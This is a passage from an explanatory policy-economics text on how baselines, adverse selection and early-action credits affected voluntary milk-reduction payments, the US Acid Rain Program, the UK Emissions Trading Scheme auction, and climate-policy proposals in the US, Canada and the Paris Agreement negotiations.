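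The second round offers a better test of whether the aid changed what farmers did. National authorities had to tell applicants their authorised quantities within seven working days of the deadline, so farmers knew before the reduction period began in November that they would be paid for only an eighth of the cut they had offered. Yet the 676 German farms that received second-round aid reduced their deliveries by 20.7%, not much less than first-round participants. This came to 15.5 million kg, of which about 1.6 million kg received aid. One large farm in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern closed during the period, but without that state the reduction is still 18.6%. Some of these farmers may have already sold cows in the hope of full payment, and any who abandoned their plans when they learned the coefficient would not appear in the figures. Even so, cuts this large are hard to explain unless most of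 these farmers had intended to make them anyway.

Rothe and Weber compared participants with non-participants but did not model what participants would have delivered without the scheme, so their evidence gives no percentage for additionality like GAO's for the American programme. It shows that the EU paid for many reductions that would have happened anyway, but not what share of the 833,551 tonnes these made up.

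The reduction was also small compared with the surplus. It equalled about 2% of the milk that EU farmers delivered in an average quarter of 2016, and Rothe and Weber judged it too small to rebalance the market. Other farmers could offset part of it by expanding. Before the scheme existed, the economist Alan Matthews warned about this in CAP Reform's *Council supports voluntary milk reduction scheme*, and about paying farmers who were planning to cut anyway. He also reported the view of the European Milk Board, a farmers' group that favours managing production, that cuts would work only if the EU capped everyone's deliveries at the same time.

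The German figures provide some support for the warning. In Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia, Schleswig-Holstein, Bremen and Hamburg, first-round participants cut their deliveries by about 154,000 tonnes, while non-participants raised theirs by 25,000, offsetting about a sixth of the cut. Prices were already recovering, so non-participants might have expanded without the scheme, and Rothe and Weber leave open whether they were counting on it to raise prices.

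### Paying farmers not to expand

Two other payments from the same period rewarded farmers for holding their output steady. The Dutch cooperative FrieslandCampina introduced one at the end of 2015, when its members were delivering more milk than it could process and it was selling the excess for less than 15 cents a kilogram. According to CAP Reform, members received an extra 2 cents on every kilogram they delivered from 1 January to 11 February 2016 if they delivered no more per day than their average for 13 to 27 December. About 60% of members accepted.

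Early would have qualified for this bonus without making another cut. It would have earned about €740 over the six weeks, while Middle and Late, which had not yet cut, would have earned about €920 each. Early would have earned a fifth less because the bonus depends on how much milk a farm delivers. A farm that had expanded rapidly until mid-December would have earned even more than Middle and Late. Members could easily have inflated their deliveries during a two-week reference period if they had known about it in time. However, the cooperative had less reason to worry about old reductions because it needed the bonus for only six weeks.

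Germany's special milk aid followed the EU scheme in 2017. The EU had given member states €350 million to help livestock farmers, and Germany doubled its share to €115.9 million. To qualify, a farmer had to deliver no more milk from February to April 2017 than in the same months of 2016, and still be delivering in April 2017, which excluded farms that had closed. The government then paid for each kilogram that the farm had delivered in the year to November 2016. It had promised at least 0.36 cents per kilogram. Because the budget was fixed and only 18,153 farms qualified, about a quarter of the total, the payment rose to 0.89 cents.

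Farmers could receive this aid as well as the earlier EU payment, and 5,482 applied for both. If all three farms in the example were German and kept their output at the reduced level, they would have received these amounts.

| Farm | EU aid | German special aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | €0 | €2,838 | €2,838 |
| Middle | €2,800 | €3,133 | €5,933 |
| Late | €2,800 | €3,429 | €6,229 |

The special aid treated Early much better than the EU scheme did, because Early only had to keep its deliveries level. But again, the earlier a farm had cut, the less it was paid. Early received the smallest payment because it delivered the least milk in the year to November 2016. The test was also easier for Middle and Late, whose deliveries in early 2016 were still at 100,000 kg a quarter. They could have raised their output by 25% from its reduced level and still qualified.

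Both payments were expensive for the amount of milk they kept off the market. FrieslandCampina spent €14.1 million and received about 35 million kg less milk, or 40 cents for each kilogram avoided. Participants in the German special aid delivered 292 million kg less than a year earlier. Even if the aid caused the whole reduction, it cost 39 cents a kilogram, nearly three times the EU rate. But some of these farmers had already cut production for the EU scheme, and Rothe and Weber doubt whether participants would have expanded without the aid. They also object that the aid disadvantaged farmers who produced more in response to rising demand.

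Germany could have removed the remaining penalty on Early by calculating the aid from each farm's deliveries in 2014, before any of the three had cut, while still requiring that farms not increase their deliveries. All three would then have received the same amount. However, this change would not have reduced production any further, and farms that had started since 2014 would have needed a separate rule.

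## Voluntary entry into emissions trading in the US and the UK

Setting a farm's baseline too high wasted government money in the milk programmes, but the same mistake in an emissions trading scheme can add to pollution. In these schemes a regulator issues allowances, each of which lets the holder emit one unit of a gas, and firms may sell the ones they don't need. A firm that volunteers to join typically receives allowances equal to its baseline. If it would have emitted less anyway, it can sell the spare allowances to another firm, which will use them to emit more.

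### Three firms that may join

Suppose a firm has a baseline of *B*, would emit *E* if it stayed out, and can sell allowances at a price *P*. If it joins and changes nothing, it gains

*P*(*B* − *E*)

This is a profit if *E* is below *B*, and a loss if *E* is above it, because the firm must then buy allowances to cover the difference. Now suppose the firm could also cut *a* units at a cost of *c* each, where *c* is less than *P*. Its gain from joining is then

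*P*(*B* − *E*) + (*P* − *c*)*a*

and it joins if the total is positive. Only the second term involves a real reduction.

Three hypothetical firms each have a baseline of 100 units. Since the reference period, one has shrunk, one has stayed the same and one has grown. Allowances sell for $10, and each firm could cut 10 units at $4 per unit.

| Firm | Emissions if it stays out | Gain or loss on allowances | Gain from cheap cuts | Decision |
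|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk | 70 | +$300 | $60 | Joins |
| Steady | 100 | $0 | $60 | Joins |
| Grown | 130 | −$300 | $60 | Stays out |

The baselines are correct on average, since they and the emissions both total 300 units. If the law made all three firms join, Grown would need the 30 allowances that Shrunk could spare, and the errors would cancel out. In a voluntary scheme, Grown stays out and Shrunk's 30 allowances go to someone else.

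Suppose the buyers are firms the scheme already regulates, which hold 500 allowances. Before anyone volunteers, total emissions are 800 units, 500 from the regulated firms and 300 from the other three. When Shrunk and Steady join, the regulator issues another 200 allowances. The two firms make their cheap cuts, emit 150 units between them and sell 50 allowances. The regulated firms now emit 550 units and Grown still emits 130, so total emissions rise to 830. The 20 units of real cuts only replace cuts that the regulated firms would have made, and Shrunk's 30 excess allowances permit 30 units of extra pollution.

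Voluntary entry still saves money. The regulated firms avoid 50 units of cuts, which would have cost them about $10 each, while the volunteers spend $80 on theirs. The saving is $420, so entry is worthwhile if each of the 30 extra units of emissions does less than $14 of damage.

### Power plants in the US Acid Rain Program

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions to half their 1980 level. From 1995 to 1999 the programme regulated only 263 of the largest and dirtiest generating units, and it covered most of the rest from 2000. The Substitution provision let a company that owned or operated one of the 263 enter its other units early and receive allowances for them.

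The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated these allowances by multiplying a unit's average fuel use in 1985–87 by an emission rate. The original rule used the unit's actual rate in 1985 or its legal limit that year, whichever was lower. After environmental groups objected that this would create excess allowances, the EPA changed the rule to use the lowest of four rates, one of which was the higher of the unit's actual rates in 1989 and 1990. A unit that had switched to cleaner coal in 1987 therefore got no credit, while one that switched in 1991 got full credit. Nearly all the data predated the law, so companies had little room to inflate their baselines.

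*Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Montero, 1999) tested for adverse selection using data from 1995, the programme's first year. The working-paper version identified 620 eligible units, of which 182 joined. Sulphur dioxide emissions from the units that joined had been falling for years, while those from the other 438 had been rising.

| Year | Units that joined (thousand tons) | Eligible units that stayed out (thousand tons) |
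|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,377 | 2,104 |
| 1990 | 1,272 | 2,386 |
| 1993 | 973 | 2,505 |
| 1995 | 853 | 2,884 |

The EPA could not approve any applications until the second half of 1993, so Montero assumed that the provision had caused none of the decline up to that year. The main cause was cheaper rail transport, which made low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming affordable for power plants in the Midwest. A few states had also set their own limits.

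In 1995 the units that joined received 1,329,000 allowances and emitted 853,000 tons. To find out how much of the gap was a real reduction, Montero estimated what they would have emitted outside the programme. He ran regressions on 1,852 units, relating each unit's fuel use and emission rate in 1995 to its figures for 1993. The regression for emission rates allowed for factors such as distance from the Powder River Basin, state limits and existing pollution controls. Joining had no detectable effect on how much fuel a unit burned, but units that joined lowered their emission rates more than similar units that stayed out.

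From this Montero estimated that the provision had led the volunteers to cut 226,000 tons. The other 250,000 or so allowances, about 19% of those the volunteers received, were excess. The estimate is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the real cuts runs from 74,000 to 378,000 tons, which implies between about 100,000 and 400,000 excess allowances. The method could also overstate the provision's effect if the volunteers' units were going to become cleaner after 1993 anyway. Montero checked for such a trend between 1988 and 1993 and found no sign that the volunteers' rates had been falling faster than those of comparable units.

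He then modelled the decision to join. A coal-fired unit with average characteristics had a 32% chance of joining. Raising its expected surplus of allowances by one standard deviation increased the chance to 84%. A similar increase in its emission rate, which usually meant cheaper cuts were available, raised it to 70%. Some units joined despite being short of allowances, because those that entered by January 1995 escaped later, stricter limits on nitrogen oxides. Adverse selection was therefore strong, but companies also used the provision to make cheap reductions, as Congress had intended.

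Montero's cost-benefit calculation has the same parts as the three-firm example. The volunteers' cheap cuts saved $16.7 million, and their excess allowances let other plants avoid spending $32.3 million on cuts. He put the damage from the extra pollution at about $51 million, by valuing it at $300 a ton and discounting it from 2000, when he assumed it would occur. The net result was a loss of $2 million, with a confidence interval from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million, so at $300 a ton the provision could easily have been worthwhile. At EPA's own estimate of $2,326 a ton for the harm to health, the loss is several hundred million dollars.

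### The UK auction of 2002

In March 2002, the UK opened what Smith (2007), in *The UK Emissions Trading Scheme auction*, calls the world's first large-scale greenhouse gas trading scheme. The government was already close to meeting its international targets and saw little reason to force firms to cut emissions further. It wanted British companies and the City of London to gain trading experience before a European market opened, so it offered volunteers £215 million over five years.

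Each volunteer chose which of its operations to enter, so a company could apply the logic of the three-firm example to its own factories. Its baseline was normally its average emissions in 1998, 1999 and 2000. At an auction on 11 and 12 March 2002, firms offered to cut their emissions below their baselines by 2006. The environment department, Defra, opened at £100 per tonne of reduction in 2006 and asked each firm how much it would cut at that price. It lowered the price in rounds until the price multiplied by the total cuts offered fitted the budget.

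The UK auction began with 38 bidders and ended after nine rounds at a price of £53.37 for each tonne promised for 2006. According to *The UK Emissions Trading Scheme* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, 34 organisations promised to cut 4.03 million tonnes by 2006, or 13% of their combined baselines. Their targets rose in five equal annual steps, so each tonne promised for 2006 required three tonnes of reductions over the five years (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1). The government therefore paid £17.79 for each tonne below baseline.

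Each year a firm received allowances equal to its baseline minus that year's target. A firm already far below its baseline could earn money twice, first from the government for the reduction it had promised and then by selling its unused allowances. The sales turned out to be worth much less than the government payments. Allowances peaked at about £12.50 in autumn 2002, fell to £2.50 or less within months, and were still at about £2 in January 2007.

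As the price in the auction fell by almost half, the reductions that firms offered fell by only 4%, from 4.89 to 4.68 million tonnes. (Defra accepted less than the final offer because it allowed no firm more than 20% of the budget.) The auditor's consultants concluded that most bidders would have sold large reductions for much less. We would also expect firms to bid this way if they had already made the cuts, since delivering them would cost nothing.

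### Firms already below their baselines

The National Audit Office examined the four firms that reported the largest reductions in 2002, which together held more than half of the government's funding. They were BP, the refrigerant makers Ineos Fluor and Rhodia Organique Fine, and Invista, which made raw materials for nylon. The operations they entered in the scheme emitted 34.2 million tonnes in 1998, 12.8 million in 1999, 10.8 million in 2000 and 10.3 million in 2001. The high 1998 figure raised their combined baseline, a simple average, to 19.4 million tonnes, nearly twice what they emitted the year before the scheme began.

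Defra had expected something like this. Under its rules, if a firm's emissions in any reference year exceeded the legal limit in force in January 2002, Defra used the limit instead to calculate the firm's baseline. This lowered the four firms' baselines to 13.3 million tonnes, which was still more than they had emitted in either 2000 or 2001. Only BP had to cut its emissions below its average for those two years to meet its 2006 target.

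Ineos Fluor had the most to gain. It promised a cut of 806,000 tonnes, which Smith gives as 43% of its baseline, so the baseline must have been about 1.86 million tonnes. According to the auditor's figures, its emissions in 2000 and 2001 averaged about 1.3 million tonnes less than that. The company could therefore nearly double its emissions and still collect the full £43 million. It had wanted to sell another 650,000 tonnes of reductions, but was already at the 20% limit. Before the auction, it had already made about nine-tenths of all the reductions it wanted to sell.

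In the first year, the 31 firms still in the scheme reported reductions of 4.64 million tonnes against a target of 0.79 million, and had already passed their target for 2006. Such a wide margin more likely means that the targets required very little, although the Environmental Defense Fund (2015), an American campaign group, cites almost identical figures for 2002 as evidence of overwhelming success. *Assessing the performance of the UK Emissions Trading Scheme* (Smith and Swierzbinski, 2007) evaluates the scheme's efficiency and environmental effect from firms' behaviour in the auction and in later trading.

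The four large firms accounted for 3.78 million tonnes of the reported reductions. The National Audit Office's consultants attributed 66% of this to the scheme and the rest to other causes, and the office announced that the scheme had generated most of the reductions. The consultants found that Rhodia planned new equipment solely because of the scheme, and that Ineos Fluor and Invista were investing more in pollution control than would have been profitable without it.

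Even so, a 66% share is hard to reconcile with the firms' earlier emissions. The four emitted about 9.5 million tonnes in 2002. If the scheme caused 2.5 million tonnes of reductions, they would have emitted about 12 million without it, or 1.7 million more than in 2001. Some of the 2001 cuts may have been early responses to the scheme, which the government announced in March 2000, and some firms expected production to grow. But three of the four ran their plants at lower rates in 2001 and 2002 because demand weakened. The National Audit Office itself accepted that the scheme's true share might be smaller.

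The spare allowances also began to undo the reductions. Other firms used about 420,000 of them in 2002 to emit more than their own targets permitted, and the volunteers saved another 3.69 million for later. The auditor warned that if firms eventually used all of these, extra emissions elsewhere would cancel all of the volunteers' reductions beyond their targets.

### Why the emissions had fallen

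The four firms' emissions were below their baselines for several reasons. Some of the decline was deliberate. BP had set a target of emitting 10% less than in 1990 and reached it by the end of 2001, and Invista had made a major investment in pollution control in 1998 under a policy from 1993. Some of the decline came from weak business, with lower sales and, at one firm, a plant closed by breakdowns. Some also came from compliance with other rules. The Environment Agency regulated the three chemical companies' emissions, and the Department of Trade and Industry restricted the burning of waste gas on BP's oil platforms.

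A firm's claim to its spare allowances depends on why its emissions fell. A firm that paid to cut early has some claim to credit. One that lost customers gave up nothing for the climate, and one that obeyed the law did only what was required. A baseline calculated from past emissions treats them all the same, but a regulator with more information can distinguish some of them. In the table below, four firms each emitted 100 units in the reference period and 70 just before the scheme. The middle column adjusts the baseline for any change in production since the reference period. The last column also caps the baseline at the firm's legal limit.

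| Why emissions fell from 100 to 70 | Past emissions | Adjusted for production | Also held to the legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to install cleaner equipment | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lost 30% of its customers | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Had to meet a new limit of 80 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Switched to a cleaner fuel that became cheaper | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The adjustment for production removes the surplus of the firm that lost customers. But it would also give more allowances to a firm that expands, so the scheme would no longer cap total emissions. The Acid Rain Program had a narrower version, under which a unit that burned less fuel than in 1985–87 might have to surrender allowances, although companies could avoid this if their other regulated units burned more. Companies surrendered only 3,426 allowances under this rule in 1995.

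Capping baselines at the legal limit removes only part of the surplus of a firm that had to comply, because firms normally aim to stay some way below the limit. In the UK, the equipment firms had installed to comply also cut emissions by more than the limits required. Defra used a stricter method for Rhodia, whose regulator had ordered improvements by January 2000 without setting a numerical limit. It used the company's 2000 emissions in place of the higher figures for 1998 and 1999.

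Neither adjustment can distinguish a firm that chose to install cleaner equipment from one that switched to a cheaper fuel, as many American power plants did. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know why each firm acted, and firms can disagree with their regulators about this. Ineos Fluor and Invista told the auditor that their reductions came from company policy, although both operated under Environment Agency limits. Dated board decisions and investment accounts would help, since a firm that spent money with no prospect of recovering it probably did so deliberately. Defra had much less evidence. It required only a single baseline figure from each firm, which an independent verifier checked after the auction, and it did not know most volunteers' year-by-year emissions.

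As in the EU milk scheme, even deliberate restraint earned credit only if it came at the right time. Invista invested in 1998, at the start of the reference period, but a competitor that had installed the same equipment in 1997 would have received no credit.

### Unearned allowances as the price of participation

Defra defended its baselines on three grounds. It had needed the European Commission's agreement that the payments were not unfair state aid, and it feared that stricter baselines for particular firms would expose the scheme to legal challenge. It thought that firms that had cut emissions early on their own initiative deserved some credit. It also worried that tighter rules would drive volunteers away.

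The last worry was reasonable. Defra wrote to about 5,000 companies in August 2001, and only 30 had registered interest by the end of September. It hired a public relations firm and then appointed a former chief executive of Shell to promote the scheme. By 15 February 2002, ten days before the planned auction, only seven firms had committed, and on 20 February Defra postponed the auction for the second time. A trading scheme also needs enough participants to create a market, and one of the government's main aims was for firms to learn how to trade.

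The US Acid Rain Program suggests that generous allowances don't always attract volunteers. A separate part of the program let factories and small generators join with allowances roughly equal to their past emissions. When Montero wrote, only three industrial plants had found joining profitable. He thought that for most, cutting emissions and taking part cost more than they could earn from selling allowances.

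If the regulator in the three-firm example lowers every baseline from 100 to 70, Shrunk still joins because it can sell the 10 units it cuts cheaply, but it no longer has any excess allowances. Steady leaves and no longer makes its 10 units of cheap cuts. Total emissions return to 800 units, and the saving falls from $420 to $60. The looser baseline, which keeps Steady in, therefore saves $360 more but adds 30 units of pollution, so it is the better choice only if each extra unit does less than $12 of damage.

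By this reasoning, unearned allowances can be justified if they bring in firms like Steady. The defence is weaker for allowances that went to firms which would have joined anyway. The National Audit Office judged from its consultants' discussions with the four large companies that all four could probably still have taken part with tighter baselines. Defra replied that it was more concerned about smaller organisations, but a rule generous enough to keep them in the scheme gave most of its surplus to a few large firms. The benefits of a working market were also modest. In the first year, only 866 of the nearly 6,000 other companies eligible to trade did so, and about half of those traded just once.

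The surplus eventually became a problem for the market. In the first two years the volunteers beat their targets by 7.41 million tonnes, and Smith reports that by the end of 2004 the stock of saved allowances looked likely to exceed 10 million. With so many for sale, other companies could meet their targets by buying allowances for a few pounds a tonne and had little reason to cut their own emissions. Defra considered cancelling allowances, but to shrink the stock to the size it wanted, it would have had to cancel about 15 million, including some that firms had already sold.

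Instead, Defra asked the firms with the largest surpluses for further reductions, as the auditor had recommended. In November 2004 six companies, including all four that the auditor examined, agreed to additional reductions of 8.9 million tonnes. They had some financial reason to agree, since a smaller surplus would raise the value of the allowances they kept. Smith found no response in the market price when Defra announced the deal, though he suggests traders may have anticipated it that April, when the price rose from £2 to £4.

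## Credit for early action and baseline protection in climate policy

In the late 1990s, North American companies had reason to fear that cutting their greenhouse gas emissions would cost them allowances later. The Kyoto Protocol, negotiated in December 1997, would limit US emissions in 2008–12 to 7% below their 1990 level and Canadian emissions to 6% below. Neither government had decided how to share its limit among companies, but either might allocate allowances according to recent emissions (grandfathering). *Closing the Gap* (Rolfe, Michaelowa and Dutschke, 1999) reports that Denmark's parliament did this in May 1999, when it allocated power companies' allowances according to their emissions in 1994–98.

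A company that had cut emissions early could avoid a low baseline in the British scheme by staying out, but a national cap would be compulsory. Only the early cut was voluntary, and the ratchet effect gave companies a reason to delay it.

Policymakers discussed two remedies. Credit for early action would give a company extra allowances for cuts it made before the cap began. Baseline protection would calculate its later allocation as if it had never made those cuts.

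### The American register and the Senate bills

Section 1605(b) of the US Energy Policy Act of 1992 created a voluntary register where companies could report emissions cuts to the federal government. Reported cuts from individual projects rose from 74 million tons of carbon dioxide in 1994 to an estimated 263 million in 1998. Reporting a cut gave a company no legal rights. The government did not verify the reports, and two companies sometimes reported the same cut (Michaelowa and Stronzik, *Early crediting of emissions reduction*, 1999).

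In October 1998 a group of senators introduced a bill to turn voluntary emissions cuts into allowances. John Chafee, Joseph Lieberman and Connie Mack reintroduced it in March 1999 as the Credit for Voluntary Reductions Act. Mack firmly opposed climate policy, but he argued that companies should be able to protect themselves in case a future Congress imposed a cap.

The Chafee bill offered a company one credit for each ton its emissions fell below their average in a base period. Companies could choose a base period as early as 1990. Credits would accumulate every year until a cap or carbon tax began, so a company that cut its annual emissions by one ton in 1991 could have 13 credits by 2003. Companies could also claim credit for cuts they had made since 1991 and reported to the register or to certain other federal programmes. The bill set no limit on the total number of credits.

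Congress passed neither this bill nor a similar one in the House. According to *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (DiMascio 2007), discussion of early-action credit ended when the US withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Senator Chuck Hagel revived the idea in 2005 with a bill that would have let the energy department issue credits. He removed the credits from his next version, and neither version got out of committee.

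Other senators proposed awarding credits retroactively, in the law that would create the cap. John McCain and Lieberman's 2005 bill would have given companies allowances for their registered early emissions cuts before distributing the rest. The Senate rejected an earlier version by 55 to 43 in 2003, and it rejected this one by 60 to 38. DiMascio thought retroactive credit would be easier to pass, because Congress would not have to assume that a cap was coming, but would be a weaker incentive, because companies could not count on it when deciding whether to cut.

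### One firm under both remedies

Suppose firms A and B each emit 100 units a year through 1999. From 2000 on, A cuts its emissions to 80 a year, while B stays at 100. In 2005 the government announces a cap of 162 units a year for 2008–12, or 810 over the five years. It will divide the allowances in proportion to each firm's 2003 emissions.

With no remedy, A gets 360 allowances and B gets 450. If A had waited until 2004 to make its cut, the two firms would have had equal emissions in 2003 and received 405 allowances each. By cutting early, A therefore loses 45 allowances to B.

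Under baseline protection, A shows that its new equipment cut emissions by 20 units, and the government adds those 20 units back to A's 2003 emissions. Both firms then have a baseline of 100 and an allocation of 405, so A is no worse off than if it had waited.

Under credit for early action, the government counts A's cut in every year from 2000 to 2007, which comes to 160 credits. It takes these out of the 810 allowances and divides the remaining 650 in proportion to 2003 emissions. A gets 289 of them, for a total of 449, and B gets 361.

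| Rule | A's allowances, 2008–12 | B's allowances, 2008–12 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 360 | 450 |
| Baseline protection | 405 | 405 |
| Credit for early action | 449 | 361 |
| Both remedies | 485 | 325 |

Since the total is fixed, every allowance A gains comes from B. In a real economy, all the companies without credits would share the loss, so each would lose much less than B does here. Some of them would not have cut early because their costs of cutting were the highest.

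A gains more from credit than from protection because the credits accumulate. Its cut lowers emissions in 2008–12 by 100 units but earns 160 credits. Michaelowa and Stronzik give the general rule that a cut of *x* units a year, credited for *z* years, removes *xz*/5 units from each year of a five-year budget. For A this is 32 units a year, although its cut is 20.

The last row of the table combines the two remedies, as the Chafee bill would have done. B must then reduce its emissions by 35% or buy allowances, while A has 85 more allowances than it needs. Rolfe (1999), in *Early Crediting and Baseline Protection*, called this double benefit an "unnecessarily generous give-away" and recommended that companies receive only one of the two for any given cut.

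### Why credit may not remove the penalty

Credit does not always remove the reason to wait, even though it looks like the better offer for an early restrainer in the table. Suppose A can make its cut in 2001 and correctly guesses that 2003 will be the reference year. If it cuts in 2001, it earns 140 credits and gets 298 of the remaining allowances, for a total of 438. If it waits until 2004, it earns only 80 credits but keeps its baseline of 100, for a total of 445. Waiting gains A seven allowances and saves it three years of costs. Under baseline protection, it would get 405 either way.

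A growing company has a bigger problem, because it can invest in cutting emissions and still earn no credits. *Is Credit for Early Action Credible Early Action?* (Rolfe, Michaelowa and Dutschke, 1999), published in December 1999 by the Canadian advocacy group West Coast Environmental Law, uses this as its main example. Firm C emitted 100 units a year in the base period for credits, and rising production at its existing plants would have taken it to 130 by 2003. It invests in efficiency and emits 110 instead. Because 110 is above 100, C earns no credits. Its baseline for later allocation is also 110, when it would have been 130 if C had done nothing.

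The Chafee bill's baseline protection would not have helped C, because it added back only the credits that a company earned during the reference period. Even if C had cut its emissions to 90, the bill would have added back only 10 units and given it a baseline of 100. Rolfe and colleagues preferred a "reconstructed" baseline, an estimate of what the company would have emitted in the reference period without its early cuts. C's reconstructed baseline would be 130 in both cases.

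Michaelowa had earlier been more favourable to credit for early action. In May 1999 he and Stronzik wrote that credit could itself serve as baseline protection. That depends on how many years of credit a company collects and how strict the baseline for credits is.

Baseline protection also requires nothing of the government unless it uses grandfathering. Under a carbon tax or an auction of allowances, A already benefits from its cut because it has fewer emissions to pay for. The government can therefore promise protection at once and write the detailed rules only if it needs them. But some of the ratchet effect remains until companies trust a promise without rules.

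Rolfe and colleagues also warned that a long debate over credit could delay cuts, because companies might postpone their projects until they knew which ones would count. They thought governments that could not settle the rules quickly should reject credit outright.

### The case for credit

The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's 1998 *Analysis of early action crediting proposals* supported credit for early action partly because a sudden cap would be expensive. US emissions were on course to be about 30% above their 1990 level by 2008, so meeting the Kyoto limit could have required a cut of 24% to 28% all at once. Credits would encourage companies to start sooner and spread out the cost.

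The Kyoto Protocol also treated early cuts inconsistently. From 2000, an American company could earn credits under the Protocol for a project in a developing country, but not for the same project at home before 2008. The Pew Center wanted Congress to fix this by giving companies a legally enforceable right to credits, so that they would know in advance what each cut would earn. It also wanted the government to recognise cuts from 1990 to 1998, either with credits or with a higher baseline, so that volunteers would not lose by acting early.

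Unlike baseline protection, credit makes early cuts more valuable however the government later limits emissions. This is an advantage if companies would otherwise do too little, but it also means a company can earn credit for a cut that was already profitable.

### Paying for cuts that would have happened anyway

Michaelowa and Stronzik mainly objected that companies would claim credit for cuts they would have made anyway. Other companies would then have to cut more to stay within the national limit, and might press the government to abandon the limit. Mack's support increased their concern, because they reasoned that if credits were meant to protect companies at no cost to themselves, the baselines would have to be lax.

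Rolfe and colleagues estimated that the Chafee bill could have given away between 3% and 12% of the US budget for 2008–12 as credit for past cuts. The lower figure includes only the 803 million tons that companies had reported to the register for 1994–98. For the higher figure, they assumed that the 1998 cuts continued to earn credits each year until 2007. At $50 per ton of carbon, the credits would have been worth roughly $10 billion to $40 billion, and most of that would probably have gone to the 200 or so companies that used the register. These are rough estimates, since some of the reported cuts would not have qualified and some companies had made cuts without reporting them.

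Credits for forests could have used up even more of the US emissions budget. The bill counted any increase in the carbon stored in forests as a reduction in emissions. American forests were officially projected to absorb about 7.3 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2007 without any new effort, and credits for all of it would have used up 27% of the budget.

DiMascio defended credit for early action as fair, arguing that the objection about redistribution ignores how the cap came about. Suppose a country can safely emit 200 million tons over 20 years and emits 100 million in the first ten. If one company had not voluntarily cut a million tons in that decade, only 99 million would remain for the next ten years. Sharing the 100 million equally between that company and a competitor gives the competitor half a million tons more than it would have had without the other company's cut.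 DiMascio would divide 99 million equally and give the last million to the company that made the cut.

This is a good argument if a country sets its cap by subtracting past emissions from a long-term budget, but the Kyoto limits were percentages of 1990 emissions. A cut in 1995 therefore left the national budget for 2008–12 unchanged, and a cut in 1990 lowered it. The company's restraint still benefited the climate, but it created no extra allowances for the government to give the company in return.

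Rolfe, a lawyer at West Coast Environmental Law, wanted Canada to protect baselines from 1999 onwards but to give neither credit nor protection for earlier cuts. Protecting cuts made between 1990 and 1998 could have used up to 3% of Canada's Kyoto budget and cost other companies between $1 billion and $3 billion. He also doubted that cutting early always put companies at a disadvantage. Many had saved money on energy, and their competitors might not have had the same cheap cuts available.

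Rolfe's last argument against a 1990 start date was that it would only move the penalty to companies that had cut emissions in the 1980s. That is true, but a 1999 start date would penalize more companies. His better reason for choosing 1999 was that protection can influence only decisions that companies have yet to make. This settles the question of incentives, but it doesn't resolve the complaint of a company that paid for reductions in 1996, after Canadian ministers had asked industry to cut voluntarily.

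### Limited pools and Canada's 15 megatonnes

One compromise is to give credit for past cuts but limit the total. The Center for Clean Air Policy, an American research group, proposed reserving 4% of the US emissions budget for cuts made after 1998 and 1% for earlier ones. If companies qualified for more than this, each would receive a fraction of a credit per ton. A 5% pool in the example would hold 40.5 allowances, so A would get about a quarter of an allowance for each of its 160 credits. This would bring A's total to 382.5 and recover half of the 45 allowances it lost by cutting early.

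Later American bills set very different limits on credit for early cuts. Senator Jeff Bingaman's 2005 draft reserved 1% of each year's allowances for them, while Senator Tom Carper's 2006 bill allowed credits equal to up to 10% of the 2011 cap. DiMascio opposed any percentage limit because it would transfer the benefit of early cuts to companies that had carried on as usual.

In Canada, a common suggestion in 1999 was to set aside 5% of the national emissions budget, or 140 megatonnes. The federal government's 2007 plan was much smaller. On 16 May that year, an official, Cécile Cléroux, told a parliamentary committee that companies that had exceeded their objectives could share 15 megatonnes of tradable credits if they showed that their reductions were verifiable (openparliament.ca, 2007). Her statement did not include a formula for dividing the credits, and it is unclear whether the government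 ever issued them.

The formula for dividing the credits would have mattered a great deal. Proportional shares treat every proven tonne alike, but a company cannot know what its cut will earn until all the others have applied. Serving companies in the order they apply gives the first ones certainty, but it favours those that have already made their cuts, as in the EU milk scheme. Rolfe and colleagues opposed it for that reason. They also thought that reducing the value of every credit would drive out new projects before old ones, because a company that has already made its cut will accept any payment. They preferred strict baselines, with a limit on the total as a second safeguard.

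### Safeguards proposed before the Paris Agreement

Governments faced a similar problem when they negotiated the Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015. National targets would start in 2020, and a country that cut its emissions before then might end up with a harder target. *Crediting early action* (Schneider and Ahonen, 2015), a study for the Swedish Energy Agency, examined how countries could receive credit for pre-2020 cuts without increasing total emissions.

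The first safeguard was to exclude cuts that a country had to make anyway to stay on course for its target. Suppose a country would emit 100 units in 2018 on existing trends, needs to be at 95 that year to reach its 2020 target, and emits 85. It should earn 10 credits rather than 15. The 95 is hard to agree on because a country gains credits by claiming that it had planned to leave most of its cuts until after 2020.

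They also recommended adding up emissions over the whole period before the target. If a country with a baseline of 100 emits 90 one year and 110 the next, annual accounting gives it 10 credits for the first year and deducts none for the second, although its emissions have not fallen overall. They wanted international oversight of the rules, including the choice of baselines.

Brazil had proposed letting developing countries claim credit for cuts made since 2009. Schneider and Ahonen accepted that this would reward countries that had started early. But the credits could not motivate cuts that had already happened, and large numbers of them might let countries postpone new cuts. They suggested that countries could instead have their early cuts officially recorded and then cancel the credits. Errors in the baseline would then not harm the climate, though the countries would gain only recognition.

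### The evidence an early restrainer needs

A company that wants credit for early action or baseline protection needs dated records of its emissions before and after the cut, and of the action that caused the cut. Many companies made no official record at the time. The American aluminium industry had committed to a 45% voluntary reduction, but by 1997 only two of its 13 primary producers had registered any cuts under section 1605(b).

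An independent party must also be able to check the records. In 2006 the US energy department began to distinguish between cuts that companies had reported and cuts that they had registered, and said that only registered cuts might earn credit in future. To register a cut, a company had to list its emissions for a specified year. The department graded each method of estimating emissions from 4 points for the best to 1 for the worst, and the company needed an average of 3 or an independent audit. Companies could not register cuts made before 2002, which excluded all the cuts of the 1990s that the Chafee bill would have rewarded. California's register accepted cuts from as early as 1990, but required every company to have its figures certified. A company could therefore satisfy one register and fail the other, and could not know which one Congress would eventually accept.

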